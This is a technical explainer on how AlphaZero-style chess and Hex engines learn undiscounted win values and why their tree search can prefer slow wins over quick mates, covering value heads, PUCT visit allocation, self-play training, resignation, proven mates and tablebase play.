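# Undiscounted value heads in game engines and indifference to how quickly a win comes

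## How an AlphaZero-style engine values a position

A game engine is a program that picks moves in a board game such as chess, shogi or Go. In 2017 the research company DeepMind published AlphaZero, an engine that starts with only the rules and improves by playing against itself. Open-source projects have since copied the design. These engines use a neural network that learns to predict which side will win from a given position, but not how soon. A forced checkmate in three moves and one in thirty are both certain wins, so they have the same value. The engine may therefore shuffle its pieces in a won position for many moves before it finishes the game.

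### The network and its two outputs

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's network as a function, (p, v) = f_θ(s), where s is the position and θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The output p is a list of probabilities, one for each legal move, and v is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result of the game for the side to move.

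The two outputs share most of the network. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a version in which a "torso" of twenty blocks of layers processes the board and two small "heads" use the result. The policy head computes p and the value head computes v. A move's probability in p is also called its prior, because the engine has it before any search.

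### Self-play and the result z

Training starts from random parameters, so the first games are close to random play. The engine plays both sides, and each finished game is scored with a result z of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, or −1 for a loss. For chess, DeepMind generated 44 million of these self-play games.

Every position in a game becomes a training example labelled with the game's final result. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes this method for AlphaGo Zero, the Go-only program from which AlphaZero descends. For each time step t, the program stores the position, the search's recommendation π, and z_t = ±r_T, where r_T is the final reward and the sign depends on whose turn it is at step t. If White wins a chess game by mate on the 81st ply (a ply is one move by one player), the 41 positions with White to move are all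 labelled +1, and the 40 with Black to move are all labelled −1. The opening position gets the same label as the position one ply before mate.

Two chess rules that end a game in a draw matter for slow wins. The fifty-move rule applies once each side has made fifty moves in a row without a capture or pawn move, and the repetition rule applies when the same position occurs for the third time. AlphaZero applies both automatically, and the network's input includes a counter for each. DeepMind also stopped chess games that exceeded a maximum length and scored them as draws; McGrath and colleagues set that cap at 512 plies. These limits let a game's length affect its label, because a player who reaches one from a winning position gets 0 instead of +1. Within the limits, a win is +1 whether it took forty plies or four hundred.

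Many training games end before checkmate. In McGrath and colleagues' training run, a resignation rule applied to 80% of the games. It ended play as soon as the engine estimated one side's expected score at 5% or less, which is −0.9 or below on the scale of v. The engine played the other 20% to the end. A resigned game still provides a result for every position in it, but it doesn't show how many moves mate would have taken.

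### The training loss

The parameters θ then change, by gradient descent, in the direction that lowers a loss. For AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero alike it is

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared difference between the actual result, z, and the predicted one, v. If the value head predicted 0.6, the term is 0.16 for a win and 2.56 for a loss.

The cross-entropy term −π·log p compares the policy head's output, p, with π, the share of search visits that each move received. The term is smallest when p equals π, so the policy head learns to produce in one evaluation roughly the distribution that the search reached after hundreds.

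The last term, c‖θ‖², is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by a small constant c, which is 10⁻⁴ in AlphaGo Zero. It penalises large parameters, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its training games.

Only (z − v)² contains the result of the game, so the meaning of v has to come from there. Similar positions lead to different results in different games, and the network has to settle on one number for all of them. Let m be the average result from a position s, in symbols E[z|s]. For any fixed output v, the average squared error is

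E[(z − v)² | s] = Var(z | s) + (m − v)²

The variance Var(z | s) measures how much the results scatter and does not depend on v, so the error is smallest at v = m. If ten games pass through positions that the network cannot tell apart, and six end in wins, three in draws and one in a loss, the average result is 0.5. An output of 0.5 then has an average squared error of 0.45, compared with 0.70 for an output of 1.

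The value head learns the expected result, v ≈ E[z|s], which is how Silver and colleagues define it for AlphaZero. The expectation is over games the engine plays against itself, at its strength during training. It is not the result under perfect play, though the two get closer as the engine improves.

### Win, draw and loss as separate outputs

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is the best-known open-source engine of this type. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, Gary Linscott, a co-author of the conventional engine Stockfish, started the project, and contributors' computers generate the self-play games. The wiki also mentions experiments that trained the value head on the average value found by a search instead of the result of the game. That average is also made of expected results, so training on it adds no information about how quickly a win comes.

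Lc0's value head differs from AlphaZero's, which outputs a single value, v. A v of 0 can mean a dead draw or a position in which either side may well win. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that all the project's networks since July 2019 have instead output three probabilities, for a win (W), a draw (D) and a loss (L), which add up to 1.

The search still needs one number for each position. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* gives the simplest conversion as W − L, and this is the same quantity that AlphaZero's value head learns:

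E[z] = (+1)·W + 0·D + (−1)·L = W − L

The 2020 post includes a sample line of engine output that gives the probabilities of a win, draw and loss as 395, 324 and 281, in thousandths. The value is the win probability minus the loss probability, 0.395 − 0.281 = 0.114. Chess players more often count a draw as half a point, which gives an expected score of 0.395 + 0.162 = 0.557. Doubling that and subtracting 1 gives 0.114 again, so the two scales hold the same information.

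A win/draw/loss head shows how risky a position is, which a single v does not. Like v, it doesn't show how soon a win will come, since a sure win has W = 1 at any distance. Lc0 also has a moves-left head, which predicts how many plies remain in the game. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) describes an Lc0-style network with policy, win/draw/loss and moves-left outputs.

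### From values to moves

AlphaZero chooses its moves with a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. For every move in the tree, the search stores the prior, the number of visits so far, and Q, the average of the values found below that move.

A simulation is one pass down the tree from the current position. At each step, it follows the move with the highest sum of its average value, Q, and a bonus that grows with the prior and shrinks with visits (the PUCT rule). When the pass reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, unless the game is over, in which case the engine uses the exact result under the rules. The engine then carries the value back up the path, setting its sign for the player to move, and updates the Q of every move along the way. AlphaZero thus averages over everything it has examined below a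 move, while conventional chess engines carry back the evaluation at the end of the best line for both sides.

In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move, which took about 40 milliseconds in chess. Each move's share of the visits at the root of the tree makes up π, the target for the policy head. In matches, the engine plays the move with the most visits. In their self-play games, McGrath and colleagues selected moves at random, in proportion to visits, for the first thirty plies to vary the games, and played the most visited move after that.

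### Discounting

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning to which AlphaZero belongs, has a standard way to make a late reward worth less than an early one. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, from Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject, gives the natural rewards for chess as +1 for winning, −1 for losing, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. The quantity to maximise is the return, in the simplest case the plain sum of all rewards to come. A discounted return multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for every further step of delay. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) writes it as

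G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

In chess every reward except the last is zero, so only one term of the sum can be nonzero. A certain win T plies away has the discounted value γ^T, where T = 0 means that mate is already on the board. The textbook formula doesn't discount the next reward, so it gives γ^(T−1). The two values differ by the same factor γ for every win, so the choice of formula doesn't affect comparisons between wins.

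Discounting is useful in some other tasks. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a γ below 1 keeps the return finite when a task has no end, and that 1 − γ can represent the chance that the task stops at the next step. A board game's return is finite without discounting because the game ends by its own rules and gives a single reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* lists plays of a game among the cases where the undiscounted sum of rewards makes sense. DeepMind's *Diversifying AI* (2023) includes a factor γ^t in the general goal of reinforcement learning, but its chess engine's label is again the undiscounted result, −1, 0 or 1.

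Using the undiscounted game result as the value target corresponds to a discount factor of γ = 1. Since 1^T = 1 for any number of remaining moves T, every position in a won game gets the same target for the winning side.

Suppose White has two winning moves. Move A forces mate in 3, which takes five plies (three by White and two by Black), and move B forces mate in 30, which takes 59. Suppose White delivers mate in the training games that follow each move.

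| | Move A, mate in 3 | Move B, mate in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Plies to mate (T) | 5 | 59 |
| AlphaZero's label z for White | +1 | +1 |
| γ^T with γ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| γ^T with γ = 0.99 | 0.951 | 0.553 |

If a value head gives White +1 after both move A and move B, its squared error is zero on both, so gradient descent changes neither value. If it gives 0.9 after both, the squared error is 0.01 in each case, and training raises both values toward the same target of +1. With a discount of 0.99, the targets would be far apart, and a network with equal outputs for A and B would be wrong about at least one of them. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, trains on discounted rewards when it plays Atari video games.

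### Distance to mate and tablebases

The five and 59 plies in the example are distances to mate, meaning the number of plies to checkmate if the winner mates as fast as possible and the loser holds out as long as possible. (Chess players usually count in full moves, hence "mate in 3".) Distance to mate depends only on the position, whereas the length of the actual game also depends on how the two sides play. An engine with a mate in 3 can still take until move 30 to win if it plays delaying moves, which keep a won position won without bringing mate nearer.

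An endgame tablebase is a database that holds the true result of every position with up to a certain number of pieces, six or sometimes seven in the ones that Silver and colleagues describe. Its makers compute it by retrograde analysis, which starts from finished games and works backwards one ply at a time. Stockfish and similar engines can look up moves in a tablebase during play, but AlphaZero did not use one. Researchers can also use a tablebase to check an AlphaZero-style engine's play, because the tablebase's results don't depend on the engine's own games. Haque (2021) used one to test how well Lc0 handles chess endgames.

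## Why an undiscounted value leaves the speed of a win open

An engine that knew the true value of every position, meaning the result with best play by both sides, would still have no reason to prefer a mate in 3 to a mate in 30. A larger network or longer training therefore doesn't remove the indifference.

### Why all winning moves tie

Let V(s) be the true value of position s for White, with γ = 1 and no reward before the game ends. When White is to move, the position is worth as much as the best position White can reach:

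V(s) = max_a V(s_a)

Here s_a is the position after move a. Decision theorists call this the optimality equation, or Bellman equation. When Black is to move, the maximum becomes a minimum.

If White has a won position, V(s) = 1. No position is worth more than 1, so every move that keeps the win leads to a position worth 1, and every other move leads to 0 or −1. If White has thirty legal moves and eight of them keep the win, those eight have the same value, even if one is checkmate and another is a rook retreat that only delays the win.

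The losing side has the same problem. All its moves have a value of −1, so a defender that chooses by value alone may allow mate in one when it could have held out for thirty moves.

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* about AlphaZero-style agents for Hex, where two players take turns filling cells until one has a chain across the board. The agents are trained with AlphaZero's loss, so their values and move probabilities depend only on whether a move eventually wins.

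Quick and slow wins can also get the same value without self-play. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a chess network on win percentages from Stockfish. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of its usual score. The researchers converted every such report to a win percentage of 100%, so the labels don't show how many moves the mate takes. They then divided the percentages into 128 equal bins. The top bin covers everything above about 99.2%, so it can contain both forced mates and overwhelming positions where Stockfish hasn't found one.

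### The wait-or-finish problem

A tie between winning moves sounds harmless, since any of them keeps the win. The smallest possible example shows why that isn't enough. A player is in a single state with two actions. "Finish" ends the game with a reward of 1. "Wait" gives no reward and leaves everything as it was. The player can finish at any time, so the state is worth 1, and its optimality equation is

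V = max{1, V}

The first entry is the value of finishing and the second is the value of waiting. They are equal when V = 1. A player who waits returns to the same state, where waiting is again as good as finishing. Waiting a hundred times and then finishing earns 1, but waiting forever earns 0, even though every choice had the highest available value.

This is possible because V measures what the player could still get with best play from here on, so it stays 1 however often the player fails to collect. With a discount factor γ, the equation becomes V = max{1, γV}. Waiting is then worth only γ, so collecting immediately is better even when γ is only slightly below 1.

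The problem is much older than AlphaZero. Sudderth (1972), in *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies*, traces the general answer to Dubins and Savage's book on gambling, *How to Gamble If You Must*. Feinberg, in *Total Reward Criteria*, credits Dubins and Savage, along with Hordijk, with two conditions that an optimal strategy has to meet and that together are sufficient:

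- The strategy is conserving: every action it takes attains the maximum in the optimality equation, so it never gives value away.
- The strategy is equalizing: the expected value still to be had shrinks to zero as time goes on, because the player has collected it.

Waiting forever is conserving but not equalizing. After a thousand waits, the value still to be had is 1.

Ross (1972), in *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models*, states a similar condition for problems without negative rewards. A strategy that follows the optimality equation is optimal if E[V(X_n)] approaches 0 as n grows, where X_n is the state after n steps. Theorists call these problems positive models, and Feinberg notes that textbooks such as Puterman's treat them separately from discounted ones. Chess fits the description if a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, and if the opponent's strategy is fixed, so that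 the replies are part of the environment.

Ross also gives a test for optimality in a positive model, which a strategy passes exactly when its own expected return satisfies the optimality equation. Waiting forever fails because it returns 0, while max{1, 0} is 1. A delay that loses the reward can therefore show up in values learned from a player's actual results, as those of AlphaZero's value head are, but not in values under best play.

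Waiting can even look strictly better than finishing. In an example that Ross takes from Strauch, the states are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. In state i the player can stop with a reward of 1 − 1/i or move on to state i + 1 with no reward. The reward for stopping is 0.5 in state 2 and 0.99 in state 100. The player can get as close to 1 as desired by going far enough before stopping, so every state has the value 1, and moving on always has a higher value than stopping. A player who always chooses the higher value therefore never stops and gets no reward.

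This version needs infinitely many states. According to Feinberg, Blackwell and Krylov proved that with finitely many states and actions, there is an optimal strategy that always takes the same action in the same state. In the wait-or-finish problem, that strategy is to finish, but the values alone don't identify it.

*An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, studies how to reach a destination at the lowest expected cost when the steps may be random. A policy is proper if it is certain to reach the destination from every starting point, and improper otherwise. The main theorem requires every improper policy to have infinite cost from at least one starting point. Under that condition, the optimality equation has a single solution and some optimal policy is proper.

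Free waiting violates that requirement, because a traveller who never arrives incurs no cost. The paper's counterexample has two states in a cost-free cycle and a cost of −1 (that is, a reward of 1) for leaving it. In the notation above, its equation is again V = max{1, V}, which holds for every V ≥ 1. A computation that starts from a wrong guess of V = 5 will return 5 forever. An engine's value head can't exceed +1, which excludes these false solutions, but waiting and finishing still tie at V = 1. If each wait has a positive cost c, the equation becomes V = max{1, V − c}, whose only solution is V = 1, and waiting is then worse than finishing.

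A strategy can meet both of Feinberg's conditions and still be extremely slow. Ross considers a gambler who wants to reach a fortune of N before going broke. The only reward is 1 for reaching N, so the value of a fortune i is the probability of reaching N from there. If the bets are fair, this probability is i/N for every strategy that never bets past the goal. With 50 units and a goal of 100, a gambler who stakes everything finishes after one bet, while one who stakes a single unit at a time needs 50 × 50 = 2,500 bets on average, by the standard formula for this game. Both strategies succeed half the time, so both have an undiscounted value of 1/2.

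### Game rules as deadlines

Real board games don't allow endless waiting. In Hex, pieces stay where they are placed, so every move fills a cell. Lovering and colleagues studied a 9 × 9 board, on which a game can last at most 81 plies. Hex can't end in a tie, so a player who always preserves a winning position must complete the winning chain by the time the board is full.

The winner can still waste moves. Some empty cells are "dead", meaning they can't affect the result whichever player fills them. Filling one leaves the position won and gives the opponent a turn. If the values are exact, this delay makes the game longer but doesn't put the win at risk.

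Chess pieces can move back and forth, so the deadline comes from the draw rules. Suppose White has a mate in 30 that involves no captures or pawn moves, and the fifty-move count has just reset to zero. White must mate by move 50, which leaves 20 moves to spare. Each move that leaves the distance to mate at 30 uses up one of them. The position stays won, with a true value of 1, through the first 20 such moves. After that, only moves that bring mate nearer keep the win, and any other move drops the value from 1 to 0.

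The repetition rule can shorten the delay, and a capture or pawn move can extend it by restarting the fifty-move count. The count can restart at most 126 times, because sixteen pawns can make at most six moves each and there can be at most 30 captures. With up to 100 plies before each restart and after the last one, a game can't exceed 12,700 plies. DeepMind capped training games at a far lower length.

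Since the game has to end, the remaining value has to reach zero, and Ross's condition holds. An engine with exact values that always keeps its win will eventually checkmate its opponent in chess or complete its chain in Hex, but the rules allow it to take nearly all the time available.

An opponent's threats can set a much tighter deadline. If Black threatens mate on the next move, a pointless rook retreat no longer keeps White's win, so its true value is lower than that of a move that does. Lovering and colleagues relied on this when they tested whether their agents could use standard Hex patterns. They built positions in which the opponent was about to connect, so that only the correct reply would win. Without that threat, an agent that understood a pattern might have put off using it and failed the test.

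Delaying a win is dangerous when the engine's values are inexact, and they can be inexact because the engine lacks information about how close the game is to a draw by rule. The network of Ruoss and colleagues receives only the current position and a counter for the fifty-move rule. Unlike AlphaZero's network, it has no repetition counter, so it can't detect that a position is about to occur for the third time. The researchers added a check that treats a move as a draw if it would immediately cause a threefold repetition, but the network still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into one.

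The other danger is that a player who needs sixty moves to win has more opportunities to make an ordinary mistake than one who needs ten. Ruoss and colleagues warn that their program may draw or even lose from an overwhelming position because small chances of a mistake add up over a longer game.

### Errors as an implicit discount

Mistakes also give an undiscounted value some information about time. Suppose the winning side needs T more moves, and on each of them it has the same small probability ε of letting the win slip. If a slip always leads to a draw, the expected result is

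E[z] = (1 − ε)^T

Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and a player who needs T more moves to win has a probability ε of slipping on each one. If any slip turns the win into a draw, the expected value is (1 − ε)^T. With ε = 0.001, this is 0.990 for a win that takes 10 moves and 0.942 for one that takes 60. If any slip loses the game instead, the expected value is 2(1 − ε)^T − 1, which gives 0.980 and 0.883. In both cases the quicker win has the higher value, although the training target has no discount.

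The formula is the same as for a discounted reward, with γ = 1 − ε. Feinberg describes the equivalence in the other direction, where any discounted problem can be made undiscounted by adding a state with no rewards and no way out, sometimes called a "grave". The process enters the grave with probability 1 − γ at every step. In a won chess game, the grave corresponds to a position where the win has been permanently lost.

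AlphaZero's value head learns the expected result of the engine's own games, mistakes included, so self-play with errors gives it an implicit discount. This is a derivation from the training target, and the values of ε here are assumptions, not measurements. How large the effect is depends on how often the engine throws away won games:

| Chance of a slip per move (ε) | Value with 10 moves to go | Value with 60 moves to go | Difference |
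|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.904 | 0.547 | 0.357 |
| 0.001 | 0.990 | 0.942 | 0.048 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9990 | 0.9940 | 0.0050 |
| 0.00001 | 0.9999 | 0.9994 | 0.0005 |

For small ε, the difference is roughly ε times the number of extra moves, here 50. An engine that makes a tenth as many errors has about a tenth of the implicit discount. Early in training, when play is close to random, a slow win is much less certain than a quick one, which gives the value head a strong training signal to distinguish them. This signal weakens as play improves, while an explicit discount of γ = 0.999 would stay the same throughout training.

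Small differences are also harder to learn. With ε = 0.0001, each kind of position must occur in about 1,100 games before the difference in average results is twice its standard error. With ε = 0.00001, it must occur in about 11,000. The network pools results from similar positions, which helps, but its output also has errors, and an error of 0.01 would hide either difference.

The way DeepMind generated its games limits the effect further. In McGrath and colleagues' training run, the random choice of moves ended after the first thirty plies, so most endgames lacked this source of mistakes. When a game ended by resignation, the winner didn't have to play out the win, so any mistakes it might have made later couldn't affect the labels. Positions beyond the resignation threshold came only from games the engine played to the end.

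A constant ε is also a simplification. Some positions are easier to play than others, and a side that lets a win slip may get it back. If the risk changes from move to move, the value is the product of all the chances of not slipping:

E[z] = (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − ε_T)

Suppose one plan mates in 3 but needs precise moves, each with a 1% risk of a slip, so its value is 0.99³ = 0.970. A second plan trades off the opponent's remaining pieces and takes 30 moves, each with a 0.05% risk, so its value is 0.9995³⁰ = 0.985. The engine should therefore prefer the second plan, even though it takes ten times as long. The value head learns from errors to prefer safe wins, and it favours quick wins only where extra moves add risk.

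For the same reason, training can only partly correct delay. If an engine's shuffling causes it to miss wins, through mistakes or the draw rules, those games are labeled 0 or −1 instead of +1, and the value head learns to rate the shuffling lower. If the engine shuffles for forty moves and still wins, every label is +1, so training does not teach the value head to rate the shuffling lower.

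## How tree search chooses between moves that all win

AlphaZero-style engines play the move that their tree search has visited most. Visits depend on each move's value and its prior, which is the probability the policy head assigns to it. When several winning moves have the same value, the engine therefore plays the one with the highest prior, even if another would win sooner.

### The PUCT rule step by step

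At each step down the tree, the search follows the move with the highest PUCT score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value of move a so far, P(a) is its prior, and n(a) is the number of times it has been visited. N is the total visits to all moves from this position, and the constant c sets the weight of the bonus.

Each visit to a move raises n(a) and so lowers that move's bonus, while the growing √N slowly raises the bonus of every other move. If one move's score stands above the rest, the search keeps visiting it until its score has dropped to their level. After many simulations, all the regularly visited moves have about the same score, u. Solving for the visits gives

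1 + n(a) = c · √N · P(a) / (u − Q(a))

If the moves also have the same Q, then u − Q(a) is the same for all of them and their visits are proportional to their priors. For example, a move with eight times the prior of another gets eight times as many visits.

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that AlphaZero's visit shares follow the move probabilities that maximise expected Q minus a penalty for departing from the priors. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) gives these probabilities as λ · P(a) / (Z − Q(a)), where Z makes them add up to 1 and λ depends on c and N. When every Q is equal, the expected Q is the same for any choice of probabilities, so the best choice is the one with the smallest penalty, which is the priors themselves.

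Visit counts are whole numbers, so after a few simulations they match this solution only roughly. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) discusses a proposal to train the policy head on the exact solution instead. That would not help with tied moves, because their exact solution is the prior.

### A slow win against a fast one

Suppose White has two winning moves, a slow one with a prior of 0.40 and a fast one with a prior of 0.05. Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* lists 1.75 as the default for c, and AlphaZero used N = 800 simulations per move in training. With these numbers, c · √N is 49.5.

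The remaining 0.55 of the prior belongs to moves that give up the win. If their Q is 0 and the winning moves have a Q of 1, they get fewer than 30 visits in total, so the example omits them. When the two winning moves have equal values, the slow one gets about 712 visits and the fast one about 88.

For the fast move to draw level at 400 visits each, its Q has to make up for its smaller bonus:

- slow move: 49.5 × 0.40 / 401 = 0.049
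- fast move: 49.5 × 0.05 / 401 = 0.006

The fast move needs a Q about 0.043 higher. For any number of simulations, the required gap is

c · (0.40 − 0.05) · √N / (1 + N/2) ≈ 1.2 / √N

| Simulations (N) | Lead in Q the fast move needs for equal visits |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.120 |
| 800 | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0012 |

Q can't exceed 1, so the fast move may be unable to get the lead in Q that it needs. If the slow move's Q is above 0.957, a fast move with a prior of 0.05 can't catch up in visits within 800 simulations, even if it is checkmate. For example, if the fast move mates at once, with a Q of exactly 1, and the slow move has a Q of 0.98, the slow move gets about 605 of the 800 visits and the mate gets about 195. The mate overtakes the slow move in visits only after about 3,750 simulations.

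Ellis (2018), in *Missing Mates*, complained on the Leela Chess Zero forum that the early engine often misjudged simple mates in two or three. Aron Gohr replied that under the rules of chess, a mate in one is no better than a mate in ten. He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if even AlphaZero often failed to play a mate in one from a totally winning position. Ellis answered that his complaint was different, because the engine also missed imminent mates against itself.

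A low prior can also keep the search from visiting a move at all. AlphaGo Zero gives an unvisited move a Q of 0, which puts it far behind when another move already has a Q near 1. In the example, the fast move gets its first visit after roughly 146 simulations, and a move with a prior below about 2% gets no visits in 800 simulations. Leela by default values an unvisited move at 0.33 below the current position, which lowers this threshold to about 0.7%.

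Leela also evens out the priors with a "policy temperature" of 1.36, raising each probability to the power 1/1.36 and rescaling. This reduces the slow move's advantage in prior from 8:1 to about 4.6:1, but the slow move still gets more visits if the values tie.

### What a longer search changes

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions per second and had one minute per move in its matches against Stockfish. It could therefore search up to 4.8 million positions per move, enough to reduce the required gap to about 0.0006. In Leela, c grows slowly with the number of visits, so the gap shrinks a little more slowly than 1/√N.

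At that depth, even a weak implicit discount could decide the choice. With one slip in 10,000 moves, the quicker win in the earlier table was worth 0.005 more, which is enough to decide it after about 60,000 simulations. But any other difference in Q of the same size has the same effect. If the value head overrates the slow move by 0.01, the search will favour that move more strongly as simulations increase. A longer search reduces the influence of the prior without adding a preference for speed.

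The averaging in Q can also make the shortest mate harder to find, as a participant in Ellis's thread who posted as Dan pointed out. Suppose a forced mate begins with a sacrifice. The first four simulations end in positions that the value head scores at 0.2, and every later one ends in checkmate, worth 1. The average is 0.68 after ten visits and takes 160 visits to reach 0.98, while a quiet winning move may have a Q of 0.98 from its first visit. Dan recommended minimax instead, which uses the value of the line in which both sides play their best moves, and so drops the early misjudgments as soon as the search finds the mate.

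Search overrules the priors when the values clearly differ. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied chess puzzles in which an intermediate layer of a Leela network ranked the correct move first but the final policy output preferred another. In 68.3% of these cases, the network replaced the correct move with a quiet move, and 45.6% of the puzzles ended in checkmate. When the researchers ran the search with Leela's original training settings, an average of 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles.

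Each of those puzzles has one move that is clearly better than the rest, and the correct move also had the highest value in 99.5% of them. In a position where many moves win easily, the search has no such difference to guide it. Sandmann and colleagues also found that the network's late layers shift toward safe play. If this also happens in easily won positions, it would favour quiet delaying moves, though the puzzles don't test this.

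### How the habit feeds back into training

The visit shares from each search are the policy head's next training target. In the example, they are 0.89 for the slow move and 0.11 for the fast one. Training moves the priors toward these shares, which takes probability away from moves that give up the win but keeps the 8 to 1 ratio between the two that preserve it. The next round's search starts from priors of 0.89 and 0.11 and returns about the same shares. The policy loss adjusts the output for each move in proportion to the difference between prior and target. That difference is now about zero, so training leaves the preference for the slow move unchanged.

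The game results don't correct it either. In its training games, AlphaZero chose moves in proportion to their visits, so it would still play the fast move about one time in nine, but if both moves lead to a win, both get the label +1.

AlphaGo Zero's procedure could strengthen the habit. Silver and colleagues define the target π by raising each visit count to the power 1/τ. The program sets τ, the "temperature", to 1 for the first thirty moves of a game and close to zero afterwards. Read literally, this definition puts nearly all the weight in late positions on the most visited move, so a preference of 8 to 1 becomes a near certainty. Leela instead uses each move's share of the visits as its target.

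Random noise weakly counteracts the habit. In self-play, AlphaGo Zero replaces each prior at the root with 75% of the prior plus 25% of a random number, and the random numbers for all legal moves add up to 1. In a position with thirty legal moves, this raises the fast move's average share from 11% to about 12%. Over many rounds, noise alone would push all tied moves toward equal shares, so a checkmate tied with seven slower wins would move toward a share of one eighth.

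Noise is more useful when the engine doesn't yet have a win. A contributor called jkiliani reported in the forum thread that noise had let Leela find mates in one that its network had overlooked. If the other moves are much worse, the search gives the mate more visits because of its higher value, and the policy head learns it. Finding the mate changes the visits little when the other moves also win.

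Leela's stopping rules can also end the search before it finds a better move. Sandmann and colleagues describe a rule for self-play that stops the search when further visits barely change the distribution of visits at the root. This can happen early for tied moves, because their shares of the visits settle at the priors. In matches, the search stops once no other move can overtake the most visited one. With a budget of 800 simulations and a visit ratio of 8 to 1, this happens after about 450 simulations.

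### Resignation and adjudication

Resignation keeps many won endings out of the training data. AlphaGo Zero resigned when the values of the current position and its best move both fell below a threshold. The program adjusted the threshold so that the resigning side could have won fewer than 5% of the resigned games. To measure this rate, it switched resignation off in 10% of games.

Only that 10% of games continue past the resignation threshold, so positions from there to mate are about ten times rarer in the training data than if every game were played out. In McGrath and colleagues' chess run, which played out 20%, they are five times rarer. The 5% limit doesn't protect against slow play because it counts only games with the wrong winner, so resigning against a mate in 30 is as correct as resigning against a mate in 3.

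AlphaZero's training used the same settings as AlphaGo Zero's except where Silver and colleagues specify a difference. They mention a resignation threshold of a 5% win rate only for matches.

According to Ellis, Leela had played over 700,000 self-play games by March 2018, and more than 85% of them ended in checkmate. The engine still missed short mates, but its network was only weeks into training, so this doesn't show what a mature network would learn from the same kind of data. Gary Linscott, the project's founder, noted in the thread that the network never trains on a checkmate position because the engine runs no search once the game is over, so the last training example comes from the move before.

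Tests of playing strength often end games early too. In AlphaZero's match against Stockfish, both engines could resign, and Stockfish did so after ten consecutive moves at nine pawns down or worse by its own evaluation. Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish as a referee, which ended the game and awarded the win as soon as its evaluation exceeded thirteen pawns for either side. The winner gets the full point without having to mate, so finishing slowly doesn't lower its rating.

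### Proven checkmates in the tree

The search can supply some exact knowledge that the network lacks, such as the result at checkmate. To test how much this helped an early network, Ellis ran a 100-game match between the normal program and a version that relied on the network's estimate even at checkmate. The altered version won 37 games, lost 56 and drew 7, which puts it 67 Elo points below the normal one.

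Leela's StickyEndgames option, on by default, extends this exact knowledge to earlier positions. A position counts as won if the side to move can give checkmate, and as lost if the search has proved that every move loses. For a mate in two, the search first has to find a mating reply to each of Black's defences. The position after each defence then becomes a proven win for White, and the position before them becomes a proven loss for Black. White's first move now has a value of exactly 1, so early misjudgments no longer lower its average.

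The number of positions needed to prove a forced mate grows quickly with the mate's length. Suppose Black always has five legal replies and no two lines lead to the same position. Even if the search tries only correct white moves, proving a mate in 2 requires adding 11 positions to the tree, a mate in 4 requires 311 and a mate in 5 requires 1,561. Each simulation adds at most one position, so 800 simulations are enough for the mate in 4 but not for the mate in 5. A mate in 10 requires about 4.9 million positions, roughly as many as AlphaZero searches in a minute.

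Unlikely defences can delay a proof further. The search has to refute all of Black's replies, but Leela sets the value of an unvisited reply 0.33 below the value of the current position, which makes it look worse than the losing replies already examined. With c = 1.75, the search tries a defence with a prior of 1% only after more than 500 visits to its parent position.

A proven mate in 3 still ties with a proven mate in 5. Conventional engines avoid this tie by scoring longer mates slightly lower, and Leela can add a bonus from its moves-left head.

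Another default setting, TwoFoldDraws, discourages some shuffling by scoring a position that occurs twice within the search tree as a draw. If White moves a rook back and forth while Black does the same, the line is scored 0, which lowers the average value of the move that started it. White can still delay with moves that lead to new positions, such as a long king walk. Leela Chess Zero undoes these draw scores once the first occurrence of the position has been played on the board and has left the tree.

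### Fast play with tablebases

In positions with few enough pieces, an endgame tablebase can replace the search's proofs. Leela can read Syzygy tablebases, a widely used format. Their DTZ files give the "distance to zeroing", the number of plies until a capture or pawn move resets the fifty-move count. The SyzygyFastPlay option limits the engine to the winning moves with the shortest such distance.

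This rule guarantees progress because the distance shrinks with each move until a capture or pawn move, and neither can be undone. In an ending such as king and rook against king, White has nothing left to capture or push, so following the rule leads to mate by the shortest route.

With pawns or enemy pieces on the board, the move with the shortest distance to zeroing may not be the one with the shortest distance to mate. Suppose White can force mate in 3 without a capture or pawn move, or can push a pawn and mate in 15. The pawn push has the shorter distance to zeroing, so the option excludes the mate in 3. According to Leela's documentation, play with this option is faster, "but not necessarily optimally" so. If several moves share the shortest distance to zeroing, the network and search choose among them as before.

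The option is off by default, requires the DTZ files, and has no effect when the board has more pieces than the tablebase covers. A middlegame with an extra queen and a dozen pawns may be just as certainly won, but there the engine can rely only on mates it can prove in the search tree.

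## Delayed wins measured in Hex and chess

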